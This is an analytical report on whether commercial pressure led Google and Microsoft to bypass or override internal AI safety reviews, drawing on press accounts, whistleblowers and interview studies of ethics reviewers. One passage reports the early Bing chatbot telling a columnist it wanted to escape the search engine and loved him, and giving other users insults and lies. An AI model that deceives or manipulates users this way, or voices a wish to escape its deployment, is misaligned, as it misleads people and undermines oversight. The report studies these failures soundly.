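In early April a Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model went into full production. After the first card appeared, Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August it said that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

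However, Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The institute could still find faults for Google to fix, but not before the public had the model. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This disclosure partly met the second commitment, five months after the launch.

The experimental label is less convincing than it was for Bard, which Google first opened to a limited group. Calling a model experimental does little to limit the harm it could cause once a company offers it to hundreds of millions of people. The parliamentarians asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable.

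In this episode, Google published evidence late, but it did not override or bypass its reviewers and is not known to have shortened their review. Late publication does not show that Google skipped the tests or ignored their results. No tester has publicly said that the model was unsafe to release or that Google refused a request for more time.

Dated test reports and the launch approval record could show whether Google bypassed, shortened or overrode its review. If Google's rules required certain tests or a finished model card before any public release, and staff had not completed them by 25 March, the release bypassed the review. If testers asked for another two weeks and managers refused, the managers shortened it. An unpublished objection from a reviewer could mean that managers overrode that reviewer.

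Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for the delay, since a safety report takes time and Google was openly in a hurry. Its competitors were also releasing products before their safety reports. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same time Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody has produced a message or witness showing that Google's managers chose to launch before the report was ready to keep up with competitors.

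### The Pentagon contract

Google signed the Pentagon deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal let the military use Google's AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products. Google therefore had good reason to expect that refusing would hurt its business.

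Google's contract with the Pentagon says that the company's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. It also says that Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, argues that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. On his reading, Google may have to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses by the Pentagon.

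A Google spokesperson defended the deal, telling the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026) that the company was proud to support national security and giving logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance as examples of its government work. Google also said it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). TechSpot reported that Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had argued at a staff meeting in January that it made sense to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity.

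### Alex Turner's account

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the deal or get limits written into it. He resigned in protest on 9 June and published his account in July. He was a campaigner, not a reviewer, but his account is useful because he gives dates, describes his own failures and admits some of what he doesn't know.

In late February he organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and about 250 colleagues signed it. He says senior managers told him throughout March not to worry, because Google's leaders would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He disagreed, and in his own time wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system.

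The proposal would have let the chief scientist appoint a seven-member review body, with two seats for Google Cloud. Members could not judge their own deals or delay a contract by more than ten days. Management could still overrule them, but would have to disclose each override in an annual report to the company's AI employees. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his limits, so adopting them would probably have meant giving up the contract.

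On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean, who did not take up his suggestion of leading the review body. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. Turner says they didn't reply at first. One later sent him to more junior staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not get an answer for months. He asked the senior employees to at least tell Hassabis whether the proposal deserved another look, and again heard nothing. At 11:45 p.m. on the day of the deal, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

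Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* says that the junior staff gave the proposal "an initial review", so at least some people at Google read it. Turner also concedes that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about.

Other employees support parts of his account. Another DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at DeepMind, said the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, published a letter asking Sundar Pichai to reject the contract (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)).

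In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many staff did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. Turner is the only source for what happened to the proposal after it reached Hassabis.

Turner's judgement of Dean is also partly a guess. He thinks a threat to resign would have won at least one binding limit, so he infers that Dean never made such a threat. Dean left Google in August, but Turner says no public information connects his departure with the contract.

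### Did Google formally review the contract?

No record of a formal review of the classified contract has become public. The closest thing to one is a general assurance from Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice-president for global affairs, who told staff at the January meeting that Google had a "robust process" for reviewing uses of its technology, according to Telecomlive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. He spoke about three months before the signing and, in that account, did not describe a review of this deal.

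Google did review another military project that winter. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its submission was among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by reporters for Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective.

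The drone case suggests that Google's reviewers could still stop a military project, although the company's explanation leaves some doubt about whether they were the cause. That project was also easier to assess, because reviewers knew the software would control drones, whereas a contract for any lawful purpose covers uses that nobody has yet proposed. Turner argues that Google cannot weigh the benefits of such a contract against its harms if it won't know what the military does with the models. But reviewers could have examined the contract's terms, including the lack of a veto and the rules on removing safeguards.

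On the public evidence, the Pentagon contract does not fit any of the three kinds of failure. Management disregarded a great deal of opposition and left Turner's proposal unanswered, but neither the petition nor the proposal was an adverse finding by a reviewer, so management did not override a review. Commercial and political pressure probably influenced Google's decision to sign, but there is no evidence that it influenced a reviewer.

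If Google Cloud still required its deal committee to review custom projects in advance, and no review took place, Google broke its own rule by bypassing the committee. But Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract, and its rules may not require a new review for an amendment, even one that greatly widens the permitted uses.

If a review did take place and reviewers objected in writing, the signing would count as an override. If they asked for more time and were refused, it would count as shortening the review. If they approved the terms, the employees would be disagreeing with Google's standards, not with a failure to follow them. Google could clarify this by disclosing whether a review took place, when it ended and what it recommended, without revealing how the military uses the models.

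## Did launch pressure override or bypass reviewers at Microsoft?

In autumn 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this but later confirmed it, making it the clearest known bypass at either company. The best evidence of launch pressure is a Microsoft executive's explanation to an ethics team that autumn of why he was breaking it up. Two later disputes, over an image generator and over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, had more to do with what the company's reviews failed to cover.

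### The Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the rules of the Office of Responsible AI, a separate group that still exists. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. One former employee said that people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied to their product. The team's tools included Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harms a product might cause.

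In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, explained why in a meeting, audio of which Platformer obtained. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. As a result, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organisation. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, saying the pressures remained the same.

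This evidence is more direct than that about Google's Bard, where a manager described what another executive had said. Here Montgomery, the executive in charge of the change, gave his own reason for it, but his account of what Scott and Nadella wanted is still second-hand. If that account is accurate, Scott was pushing for faster releases. Scott now co-leads the council that oversees Microsoft's responsible-AI programme.

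Montgomery also argued that the team was "evolving", because product teams would do more of the work. Most of its members moved to other jobs at Microsoft. An ethicist who works with designers every day may well prevent more problems than one in a central team. But the remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans, and on 6 March 2023 they learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

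The closure was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs, so it is weaker evidence of Microsoft's motives than the October reorganisation. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. It also said its overall investment in this work was rising. The statement Platformer quotes has no figures, so readers can't compare the posts Microsoft added with those it cut.

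This was a reorganisation, one of the four ways a review can fail to bind, and launch pressure was the stated reason for its first stage. Its effect on launch reviews is less certain, because the team advised designers and is not known to have had the power to block a product. A product manager would have needed the same approvals after March 2023 as before, but would have had less help spotting problems early.

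### The warning about Bing Image Creator

The team had also written a memo in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to generate images from text. In tests, prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could harm artists, and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand seriously enough to require action beforehand. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they created. The team thought it ethically suspect to say that a user owned an image that in effect copied someone's painting.

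The remedies proposed in the memo included blocking living artists' names in prompts and building a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns raised in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible-AI team.

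Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft might have made other changes. Platformer does not report what they were, so outsiders can't judge whether they dealt with the copying. The missing marketplace is weak evidence that managers disregarded the team, because building one would have meant starting a new business that needed artists' cooperation. Blocking names would have been much simpler and would have directly addressed the fault the testers found, though it might have annoyed users whose requests were harmless.

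On this evidence, managers partly overrode the team. They received a written warning, apparently acted on some of it, and launched without two of the proposed remedies. The decision came in the same month that Montgomery described the pressure for speed, but no public document shows that managers rejected either remedy because of that pressure. The memo may also have been advice to the product team rather than a finding in a formal launch review, in which case nobody had to respond to it.

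### The safety board shared with OpenAI

Bing's chatbot combined OpenAI's model with Microsoft's search engine, so a fault could come from either company's work. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such models. Microsoft says they set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required a review, because they expected to need a thorough one before release. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. The board's job included finding out what a model could do. Microsoft says the board used this process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

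The tests in India took place in 2022, months before GPT-4's public announcement. They went ahead without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, and Bing users did not know they were trying GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

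In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing. The company therefore had at least one public warning about three months before the main launch, although it is not known whether the people who approved that launch saw it.

### Bing's launch in February 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited set of users in February 2023. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot produced messages saying that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. Other users got insults and lies, according to Business Today (2023). Microsoft quickly limited the chatbot's responses, then worked for several months before people could have long conversations with it without getting such messages.

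OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building the early model into Bing because it might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article concludes that Microsoft seems to have ignored the warning. A milder reading is that Microsoft understood the problem, thought it tolerable in a limited preview, and underestimated how bad it would look.

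Microsoft went ahead with the launch after a warning from OpenAI, the company that knew the model best. The available accounts do not establish whether OpenAI gave the warning through the joint board, which would make the launch an override, or its engineers gave it informally. In the second case, Microsoft rejected a supplier's advice, which may have been unwise but broke no rule. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 does little to resolve this because it gives neither the date of the review nor its conclusion.

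Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to hurry. Platformer reported that the company told investors each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, also defended the early release on technical grounds. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios that month, as quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

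Mehdi's argument supports testing on real users after a safety review. Members of the public will hold conversations that no tester would think of, and a limited preview exposes fewer of them to the faults. But the argument doesn't explain why Microsoft would test on the public without a review, as it had in India.

### How Microsoft's account of the India tests changed

Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested its chatbot in India. When Semafor reported on the tests in February 2023, the company said they had used "earlier models". The following month, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Mehdi confirmed that the public preview of Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to GeekWire. In that statement, he did not say which model Microsoft had used in India.

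The allegation about the safety board emerged in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company's culture. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the New York Times that some colleagues believed Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that Microsoft denied this. The group also said that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, which may help explain why the claim took well over a year to surface.

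Microsoft later reversed its denial and confirmed the account, according to Madhyamam Online. The 2023 statement may have been true, since an early version of GPT-4 is an "earlier model" than the finished one. But its readers would have had no reason to ask whether the joint board had approved the tests.

The confirmation makes this case much firmer than most disputes about internal reviews, where the company and its critics still disagree about what happened. One doubt about the rule remains, because Microsoft did not specify in its public description of the board how large a test had to be to count as a release. However, the people in India were ordinary Bing users, and an exemption for small tests would have let a company test almost any model on the public without a review.

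The motive is less clear. Nobody has published a message showing who approved the tests or why they didn't wait for the board. Haste is a plausible explanation, because Montgomery's comments describe pressure to release OpenAI's models at about the same time. It is also possible that the two companies misunderstood who had to notify the board, though this is harder to believe if OpenAI advised against the tests.

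Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the testimony, which came in a lawsuit brought by Altman's rival Elon Musk. The testimony concerns OpenAI's conduct, not Microsoft's, but it suggests that even senior executives could be misinformed about whether a model needed a review.

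### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager who had worked at Microsoft for six years, warned the company about Copilot Designer, the successor to Bing Image Creator. He had spent months trying to make the tool fail. Windows Central reports that the images he generated included demons about to eat a baby and Darth Vader standing beside mutilated children. Jones also generated images of Mickey Mouse and other Disney characters, despite safeguards meant to prevent copyright infringement.

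The most worrying example came from a much simpler prompt. Jones wrote that when he entered only "car accident", some of the pictures included a sexualised woman, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. If a teenager illustrating a school project on road safety can get a disgusting image by accident, a company can't blame the user, as it might if someone had worked hard to get it.

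Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to change its age rating so that parents would know it was for adults. Microsoft refused to take it down. He then went further outside the company, in steps reported by Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* and by the Associated Press in Fortune (2024):

| Date | What Jones did |
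|---|---|
| December 2023 | Reported his findings to Microsoft |
| January 2024 | Posted his concerns on LinkedIn, removed the post when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to, and wrote to US senators |
| February 2024 | Met Senate staff |
| 6 March 2024 | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board |

Jones said that the lawyers had blocked his attempts to alert the public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. The post may also have worried them for a better reason, since it described what he considered a security weakness in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tool, and companies usually want time to repair a weakness before anyone publicises it. That would justify asking him to wait, but less so the longer the weakness remains.

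CNBC produced similar images when it covered his letters in March. Its test confirmed the problem and showed that the tool could still make such pictures, despite any changes Microsoft had made since December. The test did not measure how often ordinary users came across them. The first news reports appeared too soon after the letters to show what the publicity achieved. They include Microsoft's earlier refusal to withdraw the tool and the trade commission's confirmation that it had received his letter.

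Jones was an employee raising a concern, and none of these accounts describes him as a reviewer assigned to the product. Microsoft's refusal still resembles an override, because the company received an adverse finding and rejected the main recommendation. The tool was already on sale, so Microsoft had no launch date to protect. It faced other pressures, since it had a commercial interest in keeping the tool available and withdrawing it would have been embarrassing.

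The case shows that a launch review doesn't necessarily settle what evidence should lead a company to withdraw a product. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard had a rule for products found unfit for an intended use. An image generator that usually draws what people ask for might satisfy that rule while occasionally producing a picture that parents would find unacceptable. Without a limit on how often that could happen, Jones and the product's managers could disagree about whether the same pictures justified withdrawing it.

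### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The dispute over the Israeli military concerned a customer, not a new product. In May 2025, after employee complaints and press reports, Microsoft (2025) published the result of an internal review, supported by fact-finding from an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents, and found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's AI or its cloud service, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

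Less than three months later, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, summarises the allegations in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026). The system could collect millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Three sources from the unit said it had used the recordings to plan air strikes and justify arrests. Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them former members of the unit, had reportedly helped it build a separate, specially secured area of Azure.

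Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

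### What had the earlier review missed?

Microsoft says its promises to customers limited what it could see. It does not read their files in an investigation of this kind, and it cannot see software running on their own servers. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking those promises.

That is only part of the answer, because the second investigation did not open the ministry's files either. It relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, much of which the first reviewers could presumably have examined. They may not have known what to look for, since a large bill for storage in the Netherlands seems harmless to someone who doesn't know what is stored there. The May announcement concentrated on whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, a narrower question than whether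 it supported mass surveillance. Yet Microsoft also said it had found no breach of its terms.

Some employees may also have withheld what they knew. According to IHRB, staff in Israel appeared to understand the work's military purpose, and senior executives had to consider whether those staff had concealed information from the first review. If they did, interviewing more of them would not have helped much. A reviewer would have needed to check their answers against contracts, storage records and engineers' timesheets. The Guardian estimated that Microsoft supplied the military's intelligence units with 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war. Work on that scale should have left records.

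Before the contracts were signed, Microsoft already had a pre-contract review for national security work, but it has not said publicly whether this work went through that review or what the reviewers concluded. The company's Sensitive Use review might not have caught the problem. Microsoft's submission to the OECD describes that process as part of its rules for AI, whereas storing audio files is an ordinary cloud service. A customer could sign a contract for storage, add AI translation later, and end up with a surveillance system that nobody at Microsoft had reviewed as a whole.

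Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that Microsoft had ample reason to check its business with Israeli authorities more closely. Microsoft says it decided case by case when the Israeli government asked for emergency help to rescue hostages after the attacks of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others. So the company could scrutinise an unusual request closely, but it seems to have watched a long-standing commercial account much less carefully.

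### The stronger checks announced in 2026

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and sets out five areas of change, which match the gaps fairly closely.

Microsoft's plan to strengthen its pre-contract review of national security work drew particular press attention, including from The National (2026). The company had studied the existing process and was still "developing ways" to apply it efficiently and make its human rights checks more effective. It has not said which contracts will need the strengthened review, who will carry it out, or whether the reviewers can refuse a deal.

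Other changes apply after a contract is signed. Microsoft will periodically review how its policies apply when a project grows or circumstances change, and its human rights team will re-examine what should trigger extra checks. If these rules had existed earlier, the outbreak of war in 2023 might have prompted a review of the ministry's account. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from certain foreign governments. An engineer with such a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States, which would seriously hinder any internal reviewer.

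Employees can now use a channel called Trusted Technology Review to report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how Microsoft develops or supplies technology. The channel would accept a complaint like Jones's as well as one about a military contract. The group that runs it follows up on reports and passes them to other teams where appropriate, but Microsoft does not say that the group can suspend a product or a contract.

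Microsoft also changed the leadership of its Israeli subsidiary. IHRB reports that the general manager, Alon Haimovich, and other senior staff left, and that the subsidiary now comes under Microsoft France. The digital rights group EFF refers to reports that Microsoft fired the general manager. On 7 May, EFF, Amnesty International and three other organisations had asked the company to publish its findings. Microsoft released a summary that omits the departures and the reason the first review had found nothing.

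There is no sign that launch pressure caused this failure. Microsoft was earning money from the account, but nobody has shown that a manager overruled a reviewer's objection or that anyone cut a review short. If company rules required a pre-contract review and the sales team never asked for one, that would be a bypass. On the public evidence, the failure was mainly a gap in scope, because the checks before the sale did not cover the customer's later use. The investigators who examined that use in 2025 relied partly on employees who may have had reasons to withhold information.

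## Why do internal reviewers win or lose inside a company?

Most internal reviewers cannot give a product team orders, so they have to persuade it to do extra work, often just before a launch date the team badly wants to keep. In interviews, reviewers and the people they work with say it helps to join a project early and to have an executive, a compulsory step or a law that gives the team a reason to listen.

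### Who the researchers interviewed

The most detailed evidence comes from four studies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examines what happens when a company puts someone in charge of ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on practitioners' accounts of what helped and hindered them, and on discussions of the early results with people at a machine-learning conference. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) presents a fairness checklist developed with people who might have to use it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines why companies that adopt ethical principles often fail to apply them.

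| Study | People | Where they worked | Method |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base in California | Interviews and fieldwork |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | 19 organisations, mostly in the US | Interviews in late 2019 and a workshop |
| Madaio and colleagues | 48 | 12 technology companies | 14 interviews and 27 design workshops |
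| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more | Interviews and about 40 hours observing talks and conferences |

None of these studies used a random sample, and in at least three of them some participants recommended others. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The studies can therefore help explain how reviewers lose, but not how often. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure doesn't measure how often recommendations fail, because it would include an auditor who had fifty recommendations carried out and only one ignored.

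Three of the studies rely mainly on people responsible for ethics, who may blame others for their own failures. The study by Madaio and colleagues helps check for this because 33 of its 48 participants were product managers, data scientists or engineers, the people reviewers have to persuade. They described much the same pressures. Three of the study's four researchers worked at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there.

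All the interviews took place before the main rush to release generative AI. The more recent review by Deng and colleagues still found a lack of organisational support. This suggests the older complaints persist, but the review pools old and new studies, so it can't show whether conditions improved recently.

### Why the launch date usually wins

Suppose a reviewer finds, two weeks before launch, that a photo app groups darker faces less accurately than lighter ones. Fixing this would take more photos, people to label them and time to retrain the model, and the product manager controls that time and money. Some of the reviewers Ali and colleagues interviewed had to ask product teams to pay for such work from the teams' project budgets.

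The product manager has little reason to agree. One person in charge of ethics told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and user engagement, such as clicks. A participant in the checklist study said, "I get paid to go fast." Someone who delays the photo app to fix the face grouping may miss a target, and will probably get no credit for the complaints the fix prevents.

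Ali and colleagues heard that most product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, but then ran out of time. Reviewers couldn't require teams to cooperate, so they had to rely on charm and tactics. One found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results. Another rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. A third worried about messaging engineers too often, because she needed to stay on good terms with them.

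These methods sometimes work, but they make reviews uneven. Reviewers put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed, so the products that got the most attention may have been the ones that needed it least. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

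Some product managers may not know that their company has a responsible-AI team they can consult. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is far too small to support a general estimate, but the result is a bad sign for a system that depends on product teams asking for help.

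### Late reviews and harms nobody can count

Teams often brought in reviewers after training the model. At the design stage, a reviewer of the photo app could have suggested different training data or asked whether the app needed to recognise faces at all. Two weeks before launch, following the same advice means redoing finished work. One reviewer thought most of the anger he met would disappear if teams came earlier, and wondered why they didn't. Teams probably put off reviews because they expect trouble, and the delay makes the trouble worse.

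Reviewers also have to argue about harms that are hard to measure. A former intern at a company that made its money from user engagement told Ali and colleagues about a team that wanted to slow down some of its AI products to make them safer. To win, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by slowing them down. He never saw evidence that strong. In effect, the company required the team to prove its case but didn't collect the data it needed to do so.

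Most of the practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they had no measure that captured the effect of their work. Some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than missing ones. Reviewers can also lack a threshold for what is acceptable. When one reviewer recommended tools for comparing a model's performance across groups, engineers asked him whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and he had no clear answer.

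Metcalf and colleagues trace some of these difficulties to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley. The first is that talented people can solve almost any problem, which encourages engineers to trust their own judgement over a critic's. The second is that social problems have technical solutions, so companies look for a tool or checklist that will settle an ethical question permanently. The third is that the market determines what is possible. One executive said a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules that "don't even exist."

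Even conscientious reviewers can gradually come to accept more risk. Metcalf and colleagues compare technology companies with NASA before the 1986 Challenger disaster, when engineers and managers followed their risk procedures but grew used to warning signs. A photo app might launch with a three-point performance gap between lighter and darker faces, and the next version with a four-point gap because the first caused no scandal. NASA at least had a clear idea of which risks were intolerable, but Metcalf and colleagues argue that technology companies don't have one.

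### Reorganisations and personal risk

If a reviewer's influence depends on knowing the right people, a reorganisation can remove most of it in a day. The former intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. When a product manager moves to another division, any informal promise they made to fix the face grouping lapses. Sometimes the company moves the reviewers instead, as Microsoft did with its Ethics and Society team.

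Reviewers who push harder take a personal risk. A participant in the checklist study said that because no step in the process called for objections, the only way to raise one was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared for their careers. One man whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had started the ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem near a launch and to have no protection if he spoke up.

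Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often also the most committed to the work, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Some people also did the work without proper recognition. Of the 26 practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did it on top of their official jobs, and several volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. People in these positions probably didn't raise every concern they had.

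### What gives a reviewer more influence

An objection can seem less personal when it comes up in a compulsory step of the development process. The checklist designed by Madaio and colleagues covers a product's life from the first idea to changes after release. Teams using it examine who might be harmed, define what fairness means for the product, and seek the views of people it could affect. The checklist has no pass marks, partly because participants feared that teams would find ways to meet a number without making the product fairer. An engineer on the photo app could raise the problem with darker faces as part of completing the checklist, with less risk of being seen as a troublemaker.

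Participants had seen something similar happen with accessibility for disabled users. One said teams at first would not delay a release over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". Madaio and colleagues cite research on surgery that found checklists made nurses more willing to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen.

Checklists can also fail badly. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, and misused checklists contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Participants in the AI study feared that teams would tick the boxes and assume the product was fair. A general list may also be too vague for a particular product, a problem that Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. The checklist from the AI study had not yet been tested on teams building products, so the study shows what practitioners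 hoped it would do but can't show whether it reduces harm.

A compulsory step depends on executive backing to be effective. One participant described the effect as "magic" when a chief technology officer told colleagues to think about ethics, but the participant still could not enforce anything across an organisation of a thousand people. Another suggested sending a vice-president a quarterly list that rated every product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. This would give managers a reason to care about fairness before the launch, but also a reason to inflate their ratings.

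Laws and bad publicity can make an executive more willing to back a reviewer. Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would help, especially if it came with fines, and several thought legal standards would settle arguments that reviewers were having without support. Some worried that crude rules could backfire, for example by forcing every platform to collect data about users' race. A few worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They usually approved of this process.

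Rakova and colleagues found that disastrous press coverage was the most common reason for companies to act. Some reviewers used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The tactic works because, as one of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said, ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. It is less effective for harms that wouldn't make a good headline. Metcalf and colleagues add that companies learn mostly from each other's public failures, because they rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch.

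### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has handed much of its review work to software. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that up to 90% of the company's risk assessments would soon be automated. They had obtained internal documents and spoken to current and former employees.

Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before Meta could send it to billions of users. They considered whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading and toxic content. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team generally decides whether to request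 a human review.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outsiders regularly find problems in Meta's new products that the company should have taken more seriously.

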